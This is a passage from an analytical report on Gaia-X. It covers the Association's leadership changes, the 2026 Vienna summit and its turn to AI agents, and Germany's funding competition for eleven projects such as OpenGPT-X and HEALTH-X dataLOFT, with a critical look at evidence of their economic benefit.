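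The Association answered its critics mainly by pointing to results. Bonfiglio said on his departure that he had completed his task of laying the foundation, which others could now expand. Gaia-X (2023) named Ulrich Ahle as his successor from 1 November. Ahle had led the FIWARE Foundation, which promotes open-source software for cities and industry, and had earlier worked for Atos. In *Gaia-X Lives*, a guest commentary he wrote as chief executive, Ahle rejected the claim that the project had failed and argued that it was already delivering results.

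Fermigier was not persuaded. In *Gaia-X - Chronicle of a Failure Foretold* (2025), he blamed bureaucracy and internal disagreements and went further than in 2020, accusing Gaia-X of actively hindering a sovereign European cloud. He cited the liquidation of Agdatahub, a French company that had been a member from the first day. One bankruptcy is weak evidence for such a broad charge, since young companies fail for many reasons. The Association's answer also has a weakness, because published rules and working software are not evidence that customers want them.

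### Germany changes ministries

The Governmental Advisory Board elected Germany as its chair at the April 2026 meeting. Germany's representative, Robert Heinrich, comes from the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation, not the economics ministry, which invented Gaia-X.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz created the digital ministry by an organisational order (*Organisationserlass*) when he took office on 6 May 2025. The order transferred responsibilities for digital policy to it from several ministries, including the economics ministry. Heinrich is deputy head of the department for the digital economy, AI and data policy, where a project like Gaia-X now belongs.

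The move could help Gaia-X with an old problem. BMWK had pointed out that the state could use digital infrastructure as well as regulate it. The new ministry is responsible for modernising the federal government's IT, so it is closer to public purchasing than Altmaier's officials were. In the Association, though, Germany leads an advisory board, and Heinrich said the member states "stand ready to provide guidance".

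### Season 2.0

The common position that the governments approved in April supports the Association's "Season 2.0", a name that dates from its November 2025 summit in Portugal. The first season was for development and experiments, and the second is meant to get companies to use the results. "The technology is available," Ahle said at the summit, but ITdaily's *Will Gaia-X season 2, starring sovereignty and trust, attract more viewers?* raised the question of whether the target audience was ready for it.

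Gaia-X's top new priority is data spaces that can support themselves financially. It also wants to make joining easier for small firms, connect data spaces and supply trustworthy data for AI. The Association acknowledges some of the old criticism in its plan, which assigns one of the board's three working groups to simplify the criteria for Standard Compliance, write tutorials and oversee a tool that guides providers through the process. The Association has also gained official liaison status with European and international standards committees, which could spread its ideas beyond its members.

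In *Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X)* (2026), an interview El Español published on 4 October, Ahle said that Europe could no longer be content to fund pilot projects and that data spaces had to survive once the public money ended. Surviving without public money is a stricter test than the number of projects started. The Association counted more than 200 projects in April, ranging from experiments to first real uses.

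Less than two weeks later, the Association announced a change of leadership and promised a stronger focus on delivery, value for members and effects on the market (Daily Squib, *Gaia-X Announces Leadership Transition and Accelerates Industrialisation of Trusted Data Spaces*, 2026). A new chief executive was in charge by the next summit.

### Vienna and the turn to AI agents

The seventh Gaia-X Summit took place in Vienna on 19 and 20 November 2026. About 400 people from more than 30 countries attended, according to Leadersnet's *Gaia-X-Gipfel lockte 400 Teilnehmer aus über 30 Ländern nach Wien* (2026). Austrian teams showed how organisations in tourism, health and public administration can exchange data under agreed conditions, and the Association presented its plans for 2027.

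El Español (2026) described these plans as a retreat. The Association had already given up the idea of a large federated cloud in favour of a common framework for exchanging data, and the newspaper thought it was now also giving less priority to its promise to connect data spaces. The EU's pandemic recovery funds were running out. In 2027 the Association would concentrate on bringing its existing technology into everyday use and applying it to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

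The change of course is less abrupt than that account suggests. Germany and France had linked Gaia-X to AI from the beginning, although they were thinking of data for training and analysis. Connecting data spaces was still an official priority in June 2026.

Agents could give the Gaia-X software a new purpose. If a manufacturer's agent asks a supplier's system for delivery data, the supplier needs to know which company the agent acts for, whether that company may see the data and what it may do with them afterwards. Signed credentials and machine-readable conditions can settle the first two points and state the terms for the third. But an agent that plans production would often need data from carmakers, energy suppliers and freight companies, each perhaps in a different data space. It would then need the missing connections between data spaces that the Association had promised to build.

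## What the ministry's funding paid for

The ministry could decide how to spend its own grants, and it spent most of the money on applications. Eleven groups of companies and research institutes received about 132 million euros between 2022 and early 2025 to demonstrate uses for Gaia-X. A much smaller grant went to the shared software that those applications were supposed to use.

### Which money counts as Gaia-X money

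In January 2021 the ministry put about 13.5 million euros into a project to develop the shared software, known as the Federation Services, according to eco's *GAIA-X Federation Services* (2021). eco managed the project and divided it into five parts: proof of identity, a searchable catalogue, data exchange under agreed conditions, compliance checks, and a portal linking the other four. Its team was to write the specifications by April and then put the programming out to tender. By 2024 the open-source software had a new name, XFSC, and eco was still adding components.

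The economics ministry also paid for Gaia-X work outside the funding competition, including Gaia-X 4 KI, a project on data and services for AI research that belongs to a group of mobility projects. *Verbundvorhaben Gaia-X 4 KI* (Keuper, 2024) reports on one university's share of the project. The ministry also supports the German part of a European industrial cloud programme, in which twelve member states subsidise their own companies with the Commission's approval. SAP's project was the first of 22 German projects to start, according to idw's *Erstes deutsches Projekt im IPCEI Industrial Cloud kann starten*. Under the same programme, eco received about 6.8 million euros over two years for common service agreements between cloud providers, according to its announcement *Open Source and Interoperability as Key to Europe's Competitiveness* (2025).

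Other projects with Gaia-X in their names got their money from the research ministry or the EU. Even people in the field confuse these sources. When ten of the projects funded by the Economics Ministry presented their work in Berlin in November 2024, EuProGigant (2024), itself a Gaia-X project for manufacturing, called them EU-funded, although the event was named after the German competition.

### The call of February 2021

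The ministry issued its call for projects, *Innovative und praxisnahe Anwendungen und Datenräume im digitalen Ökosystem GAIA-X* (BMWi, 2021), on 22 February 2021. It asked for use cases that would demonstrate the need for Gaia-X and its technical and economic benefits, so that other companies would follow. Each project had to fit at least one of two types: "Advanced Smart Services", which are business applications that use data, for instance with AI or networked sensors, and "Data Spaces", within one sector or across several.

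The call listed nine sectors: manufacturing and small firms, health, finance, the public sector, geographic information, smart living, energy, mobility and agriculture. Applicants could propose others if they explained why. Each group needed at least three partners, including a small company or start-up, and was supposed to have no more than about ten.

The ministry's funding competition was open only to projects between levels 4 and 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Level 4 is a test set-up in a laboratory, and level 6 is a prototype in the setting where people would use it. Basic research was too early to qualify, and work from level 7 upwards was too close to the market, so the ministry could pay for a prototype but not for turning it into a regular service.

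Grants covered at most 40 per cent of costs for large companies and 50 per cent for small ones and start-ups, while universities and research institutes could get 90 to 100 per cent, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *FAQ zum Gaia-X Förderwettbewerb* (2024). Because companies had to bear at least half of their own costs, they needed to expect some benefit from the work beyond the grant, unlike a fully funded university department.

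The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecoms, post and railways, ran the competition. It advised applicants, helped select the winners, approved the grants and checked how recipients spent them. It was also to review each project's success afterwards. The ministry commissioned acatech, the national academy of science and engineering, to study the projects while they were under way. acatech was itself connected to the competition, since the coordinator of the German Gaia-X hub, who helped applicants find partners, worked there.

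### Building on unfinished specifications

Every funded solution had to run on the Gaia-X infrastructure and connect to the Federation Services. In the same part of the call, the ministry acknowledged that the infrastructure's specifications could not yet be fully described. A basic framework was to be ready during 2021. Outlines were due on 7 May, weeks after eco planned to start looking for programmers, so applicants had to design for software that did not yet exist.

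The ministry dealt with this by having projects follow the general principles of Gaia-X, such as openness and portability, and keep in close touch with the Association as the details emerged. One reason to start early was that engineers who write specifications without users can easily produce something nobody needs. The use cases were meant to help define Gaia-X as well as apply it. The competition also served the government's economic stimulus package, and its money was available only until the end of 2024.

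But the projects helped build Gaia-X as much as they used it. The Bundesnetzagentur expected each group to contribute to the Federation Services by publishing, under an open-source licence, the cloud and network services it designed. The Association's compliance services were not due until the end of 2023, when the original funding period had a year left. Until then, a project could follow the principles and the drafts, but it could hardly prove that customers benefited from a working Gaia-X infrastructure. The requirement to run on Gaia-X was therefore easy to meet, which makes the projects weaker evidence for Gaia-X than the ministry had hoped.

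### From 130 outlines to eleven grants

The call set aside up to 186.8 million euros, often rounded up to 200 million. More than 130 groups submitted outlines. The Bundesnetzagentur announced the winners on 30 June 2021, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *POSSIBLE project wins GAIA-X funding competition*. The ministry planned to fund 11 of the 16 winners in a first round, at an expected cost of about 122 million euros, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Funding competition Gaia-X*.

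The formal awards came on 28 February 2022 and were slightly lower. Bundesnetzagentur's *Gaia-X funding competition* (2022) gives a total of 117.4 million euros for 114 partners in the 11 projects. About 8 per cent of the outlines led to a grant. Projects received an average of 10.7 million euros, near the bottom of the 10 to 15 million the ministry had planned, or roughly one million per partner.

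Bundesnetzagentur's *Gewinnerskizzen des Gaia-X Förderwettbewerbs* describes what the winners intended to do:

| Project | Field | Lead partner | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autowerkstatt 4.0 | Car repair | LMIS | Workshops share data and AI models to find faults faster |
| COOPERANTS | Aerospace | German Aerospace Center | Shared digital workspace for the whole life of an aircraft or spacecraft |
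| EuroDaT | Finance | d-fine | Neutral trustee for data from companies, researchers and authorities |
| HEALTH-X dataLOFT | Health | Charité | Citizens control the use of their health data |
| iECO | Construction | RIB | Digital model of a building from planning onwards |
| MARISPACE-X | Maritime | IONOS | Linked data from sensors at sea |
| MERLOT | Education | imc | Marketplace for education data and career guidance |
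| OpenGPT-X | Several | Fraunhofer | Large language models |
| POSSIBLE | Public sector | Bechtle | Cloud software for authorities, schools and small firms |
| TEAM-X | Health | Bayern Innovativ | Data exchange in nursing and women's health |
| TELLUS | Several | DE-CIX | Reliable connections across several clouds |

None of the eleven projects came mainly from energy, agriculture or smart living, and none focused on the ministry's original example, a supplier who wants data from a customer's factory. The German cloud provider IONOS took part in six. No hyperscaler was among the partners, although the rules allowed German subsidiaries of foreign companies to apply if they used the results in Germany. The fear that public money for Gaia-X would go to the largest American providers did not come true, at least in this programme.

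The other five winners received no funding because of budget cuts, according to Sovereign Cloud Stack's *The Gaia-X foundation is solid* (2022), a blog post of 31 March that qualifies the claim with "as far as we know". Sovereign Cloud Stack, a German Gaia-X project that develops open-source software for cloud providers, kept its funding, as did the Federation Services. Sovereign Cloud Stack's co-leader, Kurt Garloff, complained that the government had not followed its fine words on digital sovereignty with enough action.

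Only a month earlier, Franziska Brantner, the ministry's parliamentary state secretary, had handed over the first eleven awards and declared the new government's support for Gaia-X, according to BMWK's *117 Millionen Euro für elf Gaia-X Leuchtturmprojekte* (2022). The cuts do not seem to reflect the quality of the five projects, which had come through the same competition. The original budget was also large enough to fund them, with about 13 million euros left for each after the 122 million expected for the first round. But that budget had always been conditional, and the Bundesnetzagentur had warned applicants that funding depended on available money and "political priorities".

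### OpenGPT-X and its language model

OpenGPT-X set out to build large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for European companies. It took as its example GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI had released in 2020. The partners included the AI company Aleph Alpha, the broadcaster WDR and the research centre in Jülich. They planned to use Gaia-X's Federation Services to get computing power from several providers, and its data spaces to get training material. Companies would then find the finished language services in the Gaia-X ecosystem.

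The project began in January 2022. ChatGPT appeared that autumn, and Nicolas Flores-Herr, who was involved in the project, recalled in a Telekom MMS podcast that the sudden public interest gave the work a huge push. In November 2024 the partners released Teuken-7B, an open-source model trained on all 24 official EU languages.

Teuken-7B's most distinctive part is its tokenizer, the component that cuts words into the pieces a model processes. A tokenizer designed mainly for English tends to split long German, Finnish or Hungarian words into many pieces, and each extra piece takes computing time. The project's own tokenizer needed fewer, which made training cheaper than with those of Llama 3 or Mistral, according to a release distributed by the science news service idw. It can also save computing time whenever someone uses the model. Teuken-7B is small, with seven billion parameters, the adjustable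 numbers that a model learns in training, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Small models improved a great deal after 2020, so size alone is a poor guide to quality, but Teuken-7B did not rival the leading systems of 2024.

Gaia-X played a minor part in the result. The partners trained Teuken-7B at Jülich, a publicly funded research centre in the consortium, rather than on computers from a federation of cloud providers. The release describes the model as also available through the Gaia-X infrastructure, but presents this as a consequence of the funding programme. Companies can get the model without Gaia-X. Deutsche Telekom has sold access to it since December 2024, and T-Systems has built it into a standard chatbot product for businesses. The project ended in March 2025, according to OpenGPT-X.

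### HEALTH-X dataLOFT and its health data space

HEALTH-X dataLOFT depended much more on the idea of a data space. Charité, Berlin's university hospital, led the project, and the consortium received 13 million euros, according to the Berlin Institute of Health's *€13 million goes to the HEALTH-X dataLOFT health data space in Gaia-X*. The partners included IONOS, Siemens Healthcare and the state-owned printing and identity company Bundesdruckerei.

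A hospital keeps one set of records, a family doctor another, and a fitness watch sends its readings to the manufacturer. Patients can often see only part of this data and have trouble passing it on. HEALTH-X aimed to connect the data from regular medical care with data from products people buy themselves, and to let citizens decide who may use it. Someone recovering from a heart attack could, for example, release the readings from a watch to the hospital but not to an insurer.

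The team worked on four use cases, covering the role of citizens, prevention, healthy ageing and clinical care, according to Fraunhofer ISST's *HEALTH-X dataLOFT*. It also planned to adopt existing German medical standards, because a hospital is unlikely to install a second system just for Gaia-X. The final report, *HEALTH-X dataLOFT* (Eils, Wagener and colleagues, 2025), describes the goal as health data spaces built around citizens and based on Gaia-X. The federated approach of Gaia-X shaped the project's design.

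After the economics ministry's money ran out, the research ministry funded MII-Gaia, a project to connect the HEALTH-X data space with two research networks of German university hospitals, from April 2025 to March 2026. The link, based on a model from Charité, was a data trustee, a neutral body that manages access on behalf of others. The European Health Data Alliance, an association, led the project with Charité and a company called Elbtech. Appelt presented it in *MII-Gaia* (2026) on 25 March, six days before its funding ended. HEALTH-X left behind a design and an organisation willing to develop it, but the work continued on a second grant, not on income from hospitals, insurers or patients.

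### The ministry's verdict and the test of private money

On 1 April 2025 the ministry declared the competition a success. All eleven projects had finished "with application-oriented results", and their solutions had high potential for use, according to heise online's *Ministry*. The total had risen to around 132 million euros. Extensions may explain part of the increase, as OpenGPT-X ran three months past the original deadline.

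Anna Christmann, the ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, was delighted and saw the next task as establishing the applications and data spaces as widely as possible. As a Green member of parliament in opposition, she had been among those who questioned the previous government about the project's progress, in the inquiry that led to the Bundesregierung's *Aktueller Umsetzungsstand und offene Fragen zu GAIA-X*.

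The ministry was judging a programme that it had designed and paid for, and heise online's article cites the ministry's announcement but no evaluation supporting it. "Completed" means that the projects did the work they had promised, and "potential" is a forecast, so neither word shows how many workshops use the fault-finding system or how many builders pay for the construction data space. The ministry was in a position to find out, because the grant terms required recipients to supply data for an evaluation even after their funding ended.

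The ministry had refused to pay for anything more mature than prototypes, so it would be unfair to blame the projects for stopping there. Their partners also had to draw up a plan for using the results and update it every year. But another aim of the call was for the solutions to become marketable and support themselves in the medium term. Hubert Tardieu stressed in November 2024 that data spaces needed to work without continuous public funding, and Ulrich Ahle made the same point in October 2026.

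Neither project provides much evidence of Gaia-X's economic benefit, which the competition was supposed to demonstrate. OpenGPT-X produced a language model that a company sells, but customers can use it without Gaia-X, so its sales are little evidence of demand for the federation. HEALTH-X did need a data space, but another public budget funded its next year of work. That does not prove the project failed, since health projects need agreement from hospitals, regulators and patients, and research in the field often moves from one grant to the next.

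Demand in the wider economy was modest too. In a survey published in September 2025, Bitkom (2025) found that 9 per cent of companies used data spaces and another 18 per cent planned to, while 47 per cent considered them too complicated and 37 per cent thought them irrelevant to their business. The survey covered data spaces of every kind, so the share using anything based on Gaia-X was probably smaller. Companies that did not provide data to others most often cited data protection law as the reason, followed by legal uncertainty and fear for their trade secrets. Gaia-X was designed to ease the fear about trade secrets, but better software can do little about data protection law or legal uncertainty.

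On 23 July 2026, more than a year after the ministry's announcement, the acatech Foundation agreed to work with the Association and the International Data Spaces Association. According to Gaia-X's *Bringing data spaces into practice* (2026), the partners believe the technical foundations are in place and want to move data spaces "from the development phase into broad practical application".
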